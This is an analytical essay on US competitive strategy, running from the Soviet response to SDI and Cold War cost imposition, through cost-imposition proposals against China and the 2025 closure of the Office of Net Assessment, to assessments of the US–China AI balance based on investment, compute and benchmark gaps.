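By then Moscow had found a cheaper approach. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, where Reagan refused to limit missile defense. Two days after the meeting, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defense system. The leadership approved the resulting plans in the summer of 1987. They relied mostly on proven technology. Missile engines would burn out sooner, giving the defense less time to strike. Missiles would rotate or carry heat-absorbing material to make it harder for a laser to burn through them, and they would release decoys and maneuvering warheads. Designers also studied fitting a large missile with eight second stages, which would separate early and give the defense many more targets.

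A companion program would have attacked the American satellites directly. Soviet officials estimated its cost at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. These percentages make it look cheaper than it was, because SK-1000 included a space station. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost data are very unreliable, so he judges the scale of the response mainly by what the Soviet Union built and tested.

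By that standard, the response was small. The missile countermeasures were contingency plans that the Soviet Union never carried out, and only three of the projects in its anti-SDI programs had reached flight tests by 1990. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, added substantially to the Soviet defense burden.

The Soviet figures are too poor to calculate a cost-exchange ratio. Still, excluding projects that already existed, the Soviet response to SDI consisted mainly of some research and a few tests, while the United States paid for a large research program. If SDI was meant to impose costs, it seems to have failed, because Moscow could respond cheaply.

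SDI may have mattered in other ways. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* says that SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, always felt that the program played some role in ending the Cold War. SDI was certainly a central issue when Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985 and 1986. At Reykjavik the Soviet side offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, but withdrew them when Reagan would not accept limits on missile defense.

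Podvig concludes that SDI mostly hindered disarmament and strengthened Soviet officials who wanted the arms race to continue. The order of events partly supports him. In 1987 Moscow dropped its objections to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. By then its experts had shown how to defeat a missile shield, and its leaders had less reason to fear one.

### What changed Soviet policy

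Brooks and Wohlforth make the strongest case that economic pressure changed Soviet policy, one that doesn't depend on SDI. They argue that Moscow began to scale back its commitments abroad in the late 1980s because the old policy had become too expensive. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain had fallen behind Germany by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, enough to cause a major change in British strategy.

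They argue that the Soviet Union was in a worse position than Britain. It was trying to overtake a richer rival, so keeping its position was not enough. Nearly all the advanced economies were on the other side. Its allies cost more each year and sent poor-quality goods in return for its fuel. The Soviet Union was also falling behind in the technology that future weapons would need. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with 8,668,000 in the United States.

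A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev likewise told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". This is probably the best evidence that American strategy had an effect, since he was talking about spending that had not happened yet. If the prospect of another round convinced him to give up the race, that would count as cost imposition in Mahnken's sense, even if it never raised Soviet spending. However, he was also trying to win over his colleagues, which gave him a reason to make another round sound ruinous.

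To separate economic pressure from Gorbachev's own beliefs, Brooks and Wohlforth look at hard-liners who had little sympathy for Western ideas. Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, who later joined the attempted coup of August 1991, acknowledged that the United States had entered a real technological revolution. Senior officers shared Gorbachev's worry, but some of them favored almost the opposite response, a crash program in microelectronics on the scale of the earlier effort to build nuclear weapons.

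In 1999 the Cold War historian Mark Kramer objected on grounds of timing. Politburo records show that Soviet leaders were already worried about their country's relative decline in 1980, yet Kramer argued that Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko would not have considered the liberalizing steps Gorbachev took. If similar pressure led to such different policies, the leader and his ideas must have mattered. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Wohlforth replied that a simple contrast between ideology and power was too crude for the question.

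Brooks and Wohlforth also argued that the retreat had begun before Gorbachev. In December 1981, when the opposition movement Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland, Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Solidarity took control, and he mentioned possible Western economic and political sanctions. Trachtenberg suggests that economic weakness had been moderating Soviet policy even earlier, since the late 1960s. If he is right, economics mattered more than Kramer allowed, but Reagan's buildup mattered less, because the change began long before it.

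Historians who emphasize ideas can point to people who wanted change for its own sake. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's adviser, used the word "perestroika" in his diary in the early 1970s when writing about freeing public life from dogma. New thinking also came from contact with the West. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists worked with American colleagues on public reports about missile defense and its dangers. Podvig adds that talks with the United States gave Soviet leaders an alternative to the programs their defense industry was offering.

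Forecasts from the time are another reason to doubt that decline alone determined the outcome. Several American experts who recognized the Soviet Union's economic trouble expected the country to become more dangerous. Moynihan thought so in 1979, and in 1984 the historian Richard Pipes, who had advised Reagan, wrote that Soviet leaders would always prefer an aggressive foreign policy to facing their problems at home. The diplomat George Kennan was one of the few who expected moderation. Economic weakness probably made some retreat likely, but Gorbachev still had considerable choice about how far to retreat and whether to use force.

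The collapse of 1991 needs a further explanation. Gorbachev wanted to restore growth so that the Soviet Union could remain a great power. Western economists had recognized since the 1960s that reforming a command economy would be risky, and three analysts wrote in 1966 that even modest reforms might go well beyond what the reformers intended. Soviet relations with the United States were much better in 1991 than in 1983, which does not fit well with the idea that military pressure finally broke the country.

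### Strategy or wealth

Much of the pressure that Brooks and Wohlforth describe came from the West's greater wealth. By the CIA's estimates, the United States and its allies produced about three times as much as the Warsaw Pact in 1960, 1970 and 1980. To keep up with them and with China, the Soviet Union had to spend a far larger share of its output on the military, whatever strategy Washington chose. Companies sold most of those 8.7 million personal computers to offices and households, and were not trying to burden the Soviet army.

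American strategy deserves credit only for what officials did with this advantage. The best candidate is their decision to use microelectronics in conventional weapons, as Marshall had urged the Navy to do in 1974. In the early 1980s Soviet military writers began a campaign of warnings about such weapons. Many Soviet officers still trusted their existing weapons but feared that they could not match the next American generation. This put pressure on the Soviet Union in a field where the United States had a lasting lead, and countering it would have required an electronics industry that the Soviets did not have. But NATO had good military reasons to want accurate weapons against a larger army, and would probably have bought many of them even if no one in the Pentagon had thought about Soviet costs.

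## The doctrine turned toward China, 1991–2026

By 1991 the United States no longer faced the rival that its competitive strategies were designed to counter. Dick Cheney's annual report to Congress that year dropped the term and described the Warsaw Pact as "dead as a military organization".

China was meanwhile studying how the United States fought. According to Ekman, it began trying to cancel out American military advantages in East Asia after the 1990 Gulf War, and tried harder after 1995 and 1996, when the United States successfully backed Taiwan in a confrontation with Beijing. Washington was slow to see this as a competition, partly because of its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Obama administration did not announce a shift of attention toward Asia until 2012. In November 2013 the national security adviser, Susan Rice, spoke of "managing inevitable competition" with China.

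The Office of Net Assessment seems to have noticed China's military challenge much earlier. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, credits it with anticipating the challenge by several decades in an article published by CNAS, a Washington think tank (2025). If his dates are right, the warnings took a very long time to change policy. The office was supposed to diagnose problems and leave the remedies to others, so its readers may be more responsible for the delay than it was. Still, the delay complicates the claim that the office shaped what the Pentagon did.

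### Cost imposition comes back into fashion

The revival began around 2012, when American military budgets were falling and strategists wanted more advantage for less money. *Strategy in Austerity*, by Krepinevich, Simon Chin and Todd Harrison, found no indication that the United States was pursuing cost-imposing strategies. The same year, Thomas Mahnken recommended a cost-imposing strategy against China and edited a book on competitive strategies for the new century. Randy Forbes, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment that would have required the Pentagon to study which such strategies it could use against foreign rivals.

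The idea soon spread through the Pentagon. Planners working on its defense review, held every four years, considered it, as did its advanced research agency, DARPA, in work on air combat. Some managers used "cost imposition" to mean saving money.

In September 2013 General Herbert Carlisle, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said that his command was "losing the cost imposition fight" with China in missile defense and in command and control. He was describing a contest in which the United States had to pay for defenses, as the Soviet Union had in the Cold War stories that made the doctrine attractive.

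Ekman thought most of the new proposals were too vague to use. They contained little detail about which weapons to buy, how many, or where to put them, and even less about how China might respond. A Pentagon official who wanted to win at cost imposition lacked "game pieces, the rules, and a scorekeeper".

### What Ekman was looking for

His 2014 study defines cost imposition as a narrower kind of competitive strategy, in which a country chooses its weapons programs, bases and operating methods so that competing with it causes an adversary "greater hardship – fiscal or otherwise". The adversary bears this hardship before any war, though the same choices also affect how a war would go.

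Ekman judges a contest by comparing the advantage in capability that a choice creates with the cost or hardship it brings. By this standard, a country can be far ahead and still compete at high cost. The United States has a great advantage in military airlift but pays heavily for it because it operates all over the world, while a rival that stays in its own region needs much less airlift. China's air force was well behind in the mid-1990s, but it improved cheaply by buying fighters from the former Soviet Union at a discount.

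Ekman applied the test to three contests in the air: Chinese ballistic and cruise missiles against American defenses, Chinese surface-to-air missiles against American strategic attack, and fighters against fighters. He concluded that they offered the United States different degrees of advantage and that its prospects in the first were poor.

The second is the most like the old contest between American bombers and Soviet air defenses. The result of that contest depended on a particular Soviet habit of spending on air defense, and a planner would need separate evidence that Chinese leaders share it before expecting the same from China. Without that habit, China might buy fewer defenses and more missiles that can hit the bombers on the ground.

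### A richer opponent with a lighter burden

Ekman warned that the Soviet analogy had limits. The United States had used competitive strategies to catch up with the Soviet Union, which spent more. When Ekman wrote, the United States accounted for 38.9 percent of the world's military spending and China for 10.8 percent. The rest of NATO added 16.8 percent, and the main American allies in Asia and the Pacific 7.4 percent. The United States was already ahead in most types of weapons, so its task was to preserve or extend its lead.

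From this he inferred that it might be harder to make China suffer more than the United States. The budgets alone suggest the opposite. The United States was spending 3.6 times as much as China, so an extra billion dollars spent by each side would be a much larger share of China's military budget.

Ekman's inference makes more sense if one considers how much of each budget goes toward the contest. American forces have commitments on several continents, while China can concentrate on its own region, so comparing total budgets can mislead. If, for illustration, a quarter of American spending and nearly all of China's went to East Asia, the two sides would spend about the same amount there.

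The bigger difference is in the defense burden, the military's share of the economy. Over the two decades before Ekman's study, Chinese military spending grew by an average of 11 percent a year after inflation, enough to increase the budget eightfold. But the economy grew nearly as fast. If it had grown by 10 percent a year, the military's share would have risen by only about a fifth. The Soviet economy, by contrast, failed to keep up with the military budget in the early 1980s.

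The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China spent $314 billion on its military in 2024, about 1.7 percent of its output, and that the United States spent $997 billion, or 3.4 percent. Estimates for China vary, but even twice 1.7 percent would be far below the 15 to 20 percent that Brooks and Wohlforth give for the Soviet Union.

China therefore has a lot of room to raise military spending in response. If it spent the same share of GDP on its military as the United States does, it would spend roughly $300 billion more each year. Frederic Scherer's objection to Schelling, that costs matter little to an enemy who can enlarge its military budget, applies much more strongly to China than it did to the Soviet Union. American pressure might still divert particular resources, such as skilled engineers, but it is unlikely to exhaust China's economy.

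Ekman thought the Soviet analogy might fit better if China's military budget kept growing at the same rate. He expected Chinese spending to approach $300 billion by 2020, when American spending would be about $550 billion, and thought China's could reach $500 billion by 2030. His forecast for China was roughly right, though spending reached that level a few years later than 2020. His forecast for the United States was much too low, partly because of inflation, and the gap has narrowed far less than he expected.

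Trade is another difference. The United States bought little from the Soviet Union and could damage the Soviet economy without much harm to its own. Ekman noted in 2014 that the American and Chinese economies depended heavily on each other. A measure that slows China's growth can therefore hurt American companies and their customers, and a full account of its costs has to include that harm. China can also answer a military move by restricting trade. Such a response is hard for a planner to handle because the Pentagon doesn't control trade policy and may not bear the cost.

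### Cheap missiles and expensive bases

According to the figures Ekman uses, China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles facing Taiwan in late 2012. Taiwan had 22 surface-to-air missile sites, but only three of its Patriot batteries could defend against ballistic missiles. Ekman cites a RAND estimate suggesting that 60 to 200 Chinese missiles could put most of Taiwan's fighter bases out of action. China could use other missiles to suppress Taiwan's air defenses and then send in its own aircraft.

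Longer-range ballistic missiles, and cruise missiles launched from bombers, could reach Okinawa, other bases in southern Japan, and even Guam. They also threatened American aircraft carriers, which cost billions of dollars each and have to come fairly close to Taiwan for their aircraft to be useful.

Defending against these missiles is expensive. A battery of THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles late in their flight, cost about $800 million. A land-based battery of Aegis, a system first built for warships, cost about the same, though that figure came from a few early examples in Romania and Hawaii. Each battery protects a small area, and a large attack could overwhelm it. At an assumed price of $3 million per missile, China's entire force opposite Taiwan would have cost $3.3 billion, about as much as four THAAD batteries.

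This looks like a very good bargain for China, but calling it cost imposition raises the same problems as it did with the American bomber. Some of the spending had other causes. The battery in Romania, for example, was plainly not there because of China. China also had ordinary military reasons to want missiles that could hit American bases, so any burden on the American budget may have been a by-product. Ekman says only that the contest "may amount to" a Chinese competitive strategy.

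He also thought that buying enough defenses to protect every important site would be "cost prohibitive". If the United States doesn't buy them, China has not made it spend the money. China has gained something closer to denial, because American and allied fighters can no longer count on safe bases from which to defend Taiwan. This may be worse for Taiwan than an expensive American response, which would at least put some defenses in place.

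### Whether hardened bases would help

Ekman advised competing efficiently from a position of disadvantage and looking for ways around the missiles. He did not expect to protect everything, but he wanted missile defenses at the most important bases, more places from which aircraft could operate, and spare runways, with equipment to repair them quickly. He recommended dividing forces between bases inside and outside the reach of China's intermediate-range missiles. He also wanted allies to buy more missile defenses, preferably American models or ones produced jointly, which would shift some of the expense to them but not reduce the total.

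Dispersing fighters gives China more targets to find, but the aircraft still need long, strong runways, fuel and munitions, and few sites have all of them. Basing aircraft farther away puts them beyond the range of many Chinese missiles, but also farther from Taiwan and Japan, which they would be defending.

One proposal does try to impose costs in return. Many missiles can carry submunitions, small bombs that scatter over a wide area and destroy aircraft parked in the open. Ekman suggested strengthening bases enough to make some of these warheads obsolete, so that China would have to keep replacing them as the United States kept building.

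Suppose four missiles with submunitions can destroy 40 parked fighters. The United States builds 40 concrete shelters at $4 million each, for $160 million. China now needs an accurate missile for each shelter, 36 more than before. At $3 million each, the extra missiles cost $108 million. The cost-exchange ratio is about 0.7, so the United States has spent more than it made China spend. But dividing each sum by that side's total military budget, using the shares Ekman gives, produces a hardship ratio of about 2.4 in America's favor.

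The result could easily change. If China needs two missiles to be sure of destroying each shelter, it must spend $228 million, and the cost-exchange ratio also favors the United States. If China already has hundreds of accurate missiles to spare, it may not need to spend anything at first. The shelters would then use up some of those missiles in a war without imposing a cost in peacetime.

Ekman recognized that hardening could start a spiral in which China buys more missiles and makes them more accurate. It isn't obvious who would gain from that, because China would have spent more but American bases would face better weapons. The strongest argument for shelters is that they would protect aircraft even if China did not respond, whereas a weapon meant mainly to provoke spending would then have achieved little.

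Ekman's suggestion that the United States assess its ability to destroy ballistic missiles before launch is riskier. It would give China a reason to fire early in a crisis, the danger that worried arms controllers when Marshall wrote about missile silos in 1972. It is also hard to reconcile with Ekman's own advice to avoid cost imposition when relations are precarious.

### Bringing back the program of the 1980s

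Ekman wanted the Defense Department to revive the structure and methods of the Competitive Strategies Initiative and apply them first to China and to the contests that offered the greatest advantage. He expected institutional resistance, short planning horizons and tight budgets to hinder the effort. He also wanted planners to consider how each strategy would affect American partners in Asia.

The old structure was attractive because it had a staff dedicated to studying one rival. Predicting how a rival will respond requires knowing how it chooses its weapons, what its leaders fear and how its forces expect to fight. Officers who change jobs every few years can't easily build up this knowledge, and a staff member comparing two fighter programs in a budget review has no time to.

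But the opinions Ekman collected about the original program make a weak case for repeating it. One analyst, John Battilega, thought it was "probably effective" while the Soviet Union lasted. Another, Gordon Barrass, thought the United States had beaten the Soviet Union through competitive strategy in the broad sense, but criticized how the Pentagon had turned the method into a routine. Daniel Goure praised the Pentagon for adopting the approach, but conceded that successes such as the Strategic Defense Initiative were not explicitly connected to it. Andre judged the program's council more harshly.

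These judgments support the idea more than the organization, which is what Ekman proposed to bring back. A new staff would have depended on the Secretary's interest, as the earlier one had, and would have needed a better way to test its proposals than the 1988 war games.

### The order of March 13, 2025

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to disestablish the Office of Net Assessment, the one small Pentagon office that still studied rivals over decades. The memo reassigned all the office's employees and canceled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

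That evening, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) quoted the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". Parnell also said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". This is an odd standard for an office meant to look beyond pressing problems, though a Secretary could reasonably want its long-range work to bear on his own priorities.

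Some Republicans had wanted the office closed for other reasons. They said it had paid for projects unrelated to its mission and claimed it had been involved in the Trump-Russia investigation. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa welcomed the order. In a statement quoted by Fox News, he said "Praise the Lord" and added that the order would save taxpayers more than $20 million a year.

The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, so it depended heavily on outside researchers, which made its contracts an obvious target. A New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) described the office as "often secretive and sometimes opaque". Taxpayers had little way to tell whether a particular study was worth the money, and secrecy made it harder for the office to answer its critics. The senator's complaint about projects outside the mission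 deserved an answer, regardless of the quality of the office's best work.

The savings are a weaker argument. The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the same report, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion. Even the higher figure is about one dollar in every 42,500. An assessment that stopped the department from buying the wrong missile defenses could save many times that amount. Twenty years of poor assessments would still be a waste, and the budget figures don't show whether the office's work was good or poor.

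Krepinevich argued that the office had "again and again provided crucial and often contrarian analysis" that changed how Americans thought about strategy. He called its budget "budget dust" and said the United States now especially needed sound assessments of new threats. His long connection with Marshall gave him unusual knowledge of the office's work and a reason to defend it. His best example is its early warning about China, which was right about the direction of events. Judging the office's whole record would also require examining its wrong forecasts, most of which are probably still secret.

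*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, went further. It argued that the closure could strengthen China's position by turning the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and weakening its ability to analyze Chinese strategy, which would make miscalculation more likely. The concern is reasonable, but the office's dozen people never did all of this work, and other parts of the government also study China. The loss would be greater if nobody else compared US and Chinese forces over decades and was free to bring the Secretary unwelcome results.

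### Whether the office still exists

In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. According to another account, it came back with a smaller budget.

An official list from the following year seems to contradict this. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), current to June 2026, places Net Assessment, Marshall's old office, under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The entry states that Hegseth disestablished both the office and the position of director on March 13, 2025. It gives that date as the end of James Baker's term and lists no successor. Baker had succeeded Marshall in 2015, after a few months under an acting director.

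Both accounts can be true. The list covers senior officials, and its introduction says it is not comprehensive. The director's post was on the list because the director used to be a principal adviser to the Secretary. If Hegseth restored the office at a lower level, without that post, the historians would have had no new senior position to add. Their entry records what happened in March 2025 and nothing later.

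Budget documents offer some evidence that the office was restored. The Department of Defense's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (April 2026) lists a research program called "ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis". Congress provided $3.5 million for it in fiscal year 2026, and the department requested $3.3 million for 2027. HigherGov's summary of the program's budget documents, *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, identifies the program as the Office of Net Assessment's. The department had requested the 2026 money in June 2025, three months after the order to close the office.

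These sums are close to the $3.4 million the department spent on the program in 2024, so this part of the budget had hardly shrunk. But the program is only a fraction of the roughly $20 million the office used to have for research, and any large cut must have fallen on the rest. The request also does not prove that anyone is doing the work, because a budget line can outlast the office it was meant for.

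The evidence suggests that a smaller Office of Net Assessment probably still existed in 2026, but without the director's post that had given Marshall direct access to the Secretary. The department had demoted the Competitive Strategies Office in much the same way under Cheney.

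## Assessing the US–China balance in AI

The United States and China lead in different aspects of AI, so anyone assessing the balance between them must first decide what to compare, as Marshall did with the two navies.

### Ahead in what?

The United States has its largest lead in money and computing power. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This comparison overstates the US lead because Beijing also pays for AI through state funds, but the gap between companies is also wide. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

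Much of this money buys compute. A report by the research firm Rhodium Group, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), calculates that American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. It cites an estimate that the United States held 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China 15 percent.

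Chip production is harder to compare, because American companies design the leading AI chips but rely on partners in Asia to make them. Taiwan's TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for the most advanced chips as China's Huawei and SMIC have for somewhat older ones. Goujon and colleagues expect China to make enough processors for 1.2 million to just over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to autumn 2025. China may also run short of the fast memory that AI chips need, which two South Korean companies and one American company supply.

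China leads in electricity. According to the same report's forecast, by 2030 it will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice the American figure. But Chinese AI hardware uses about 2.5 times as much energy as American hardware for the same amount of computing, so those 280 gigawatts would provide as much computing as roughly 110 gigawatts in the United States. That would still let China match American computing capacity if it could make the chips.

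Talent is hard to assign to either side. Chan reports that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022, but a count by origin doesn't show which country's laboratories benefit from their work. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's talent gap comes from its lack of compute. Researchers with few chips can run few experiments, so they learn less, and the best ones prefer to work where chips are plentiful.

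China probably leads in bringing AI into factories, though the evidence is indirect. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society, 2026), China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, but an ordinary industrial robot may use little AI. China also leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. In 2025, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and American models for 31 percent. However, a download is free and may never lead to regular use. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026) found that Chinese models are already widespread in American business but that much of this use is hard to track.

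There is very little public evidence about military use. Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that American officers planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. He believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays but offers no comparable Chinese case. His example shows that a country can build the best models while its armed forces use old ones.

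### Frontier models or wide deployment

Analysts usually explain this pattern as a difference in strategy. American companies put most of their money into frontier models, which they keep closed and sell access to. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are pursuing several other goals: making models cheaper to run, spreading them through the economy, building them into cars and robots, and making chips without foreign help. The Chinese company Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy could be losing ground to cheaper, open models.

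The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology, and some of the best robot software is American. DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

It also matters whether China chose its strategy. Chan says Chinese laboratories work so hard on efficiency "largely out of necessity", since they lack chips and capital. If so, they might invest much more in frontier models once they had enough of both. Planners should therefore hesitate to treat China's preference for low-cost models as a lasting habit, as the Soviet Union's preference for air defense was.

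### Eight layers on one scale

Goujon and colleagues tried to put most of these comparisons on a single scale. They divided the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to apps, and turned market shares into scores from 0 to 4. They scored the United States separately from a group of partners that includes the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
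|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (telecom networks) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Apps and digital services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States outscores China in only three layers, including semiconductors, where its lead is a tenth of a point. With its partners' scores added, it is ahead in four layers and level in AI models, while China is ahead in the other three. Who is ahead therefore also depends on whether the partners would side with Washington.

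Two of the scores are easy to misread. The semiconductor score averages chipmaking equipment, materials and manufacturing but leaves out chip design, where American companies are strongest. It may also hide a sharp divide within China's industry. In 2025 China made 40 percent of the world's older types of chip, which control motors and manage power, but it struggles to make the most advanced ones. The AI model scores combine how good the models are with how many people adopt them, so they can add up to 5.4, which shares of a single market could not.

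Adding up all eight layers would be a mistake, since nothing suggests they matter equally. The report deliberately uses a wide definition, on the grounds that the usual focus on chips, cloud and models "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". If frontier models decide the contest, semiconductors and cloud matter most and the US position looks strong, but raw materials and devices become a concern if robots and connected factories matter more.

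### How far Chinese models trail

Graylin writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months, has narrowed to "roughly two to three months". He gives no source or method, and most independent estimates are longer.

In May 2026 the US government's testing center for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) treats models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them:

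p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities from the exam results, on a scale where 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success. It then finds the American model with a similar ability and counts the months since that model came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the best American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

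DeepSeek's own tests put the same model only about two months behind, close to Graylin's figure. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tests that no developer could have trained on. On one of these, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Zhipu model released in June matched the overall performance of an American model from December and the hacking performance of one from February. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking. Epoch AI, a research institute, covers a longer period with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks.

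| Estimate | Gap in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin, 2026 | 2–3 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | About 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 | The same model, on CAISI's tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 with American models |
| UK institute, in Clark, July 2026 | 4–7 | Open models with closed ones, in hacking |
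| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Chinese models with American ones |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Open models with closed ones, from any country |

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. It was 2.7 percent in Stanford's 2026 index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured it at 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. The percentage can be small even when the lag is many months, because strong models all score near the maximum on easy tests. On one mathematics contest CAISI used, DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent.

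The choice of task matters as much as the choice of scale. Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, beat the leading American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known software flaws to exploit, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

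Most estimates date a model from its public release, so they miss models that companies withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. A comparison that left it out would have made China look closer. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in this field. The gap between April and September is five months, only slightly less than six, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards, so a lead of that length may not give defenders enough time.

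The comparison also depends on cost. CAISI found only one American model of similar ability and price to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. A company that wants the most work for its money may therefore see no Chinese lag.

Copying is the hardest factor to account for. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies collected at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which reports these figures, concedes that benchmarks can't separate China's own progress from what it copied. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since about half of the world's AI researchers come from there. Chan also sees limits to distillation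 and points to original Chinese research. Even if both are right, the gap could widen if American companies managed to stop the copying.

The best estimate seems to be that publicly available Chinese models lagged American ones by four to eight months in the first half of 2026. The gap has fluctuated. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then grew to 9 by November. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that the lag could reach nine months.

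### The balance seen from Beijing

In Chinese plans, the competition is more about using AI than about building the most capable model. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry, health care, government and the rest of society. The plan sets targets of 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2029, which Goujon and colleagues call vague and difficult to quantify. China's latest five-year plan makes robotics a priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign restrictions, especially on chips.

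The State Council also wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", a phrase the House committees quote as evidence of a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Graylin argues that open models came out of commercial competition. Alibaba, for example, wanted customers for its cloud services, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Both companies had released open models before the plan appeared, which supports his account of how the practice began. But Beijing has since adopted it as policy, and Xi Jinping endorsed it again in July 2026, so the House committees may be right that it is now part of such a strategy.

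A Chinese assessor would probably be less confident than American headlines suggest. Liang told investors that the largest American models use 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, while Chinese companies were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked the compute to train larger ones. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, said Mythos had left China under "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could find flaws in Chinese software that China could not yet find itself.

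This fear may have changed Beijing's priorities since it wrote the AI+ plan. Goujon and colleagues think Mythos made the frontier more urgent for China, just as the country had settled into a strategy of "good enough" open models. The public plans are also a poor guide to what the Chinese military wants from AI.

### What is likely to last

On the evidence, only a few strengths and weaknesses appear lasting enough to base a competitive strategy on, and several of the best-known advantages could disappear within a few years.

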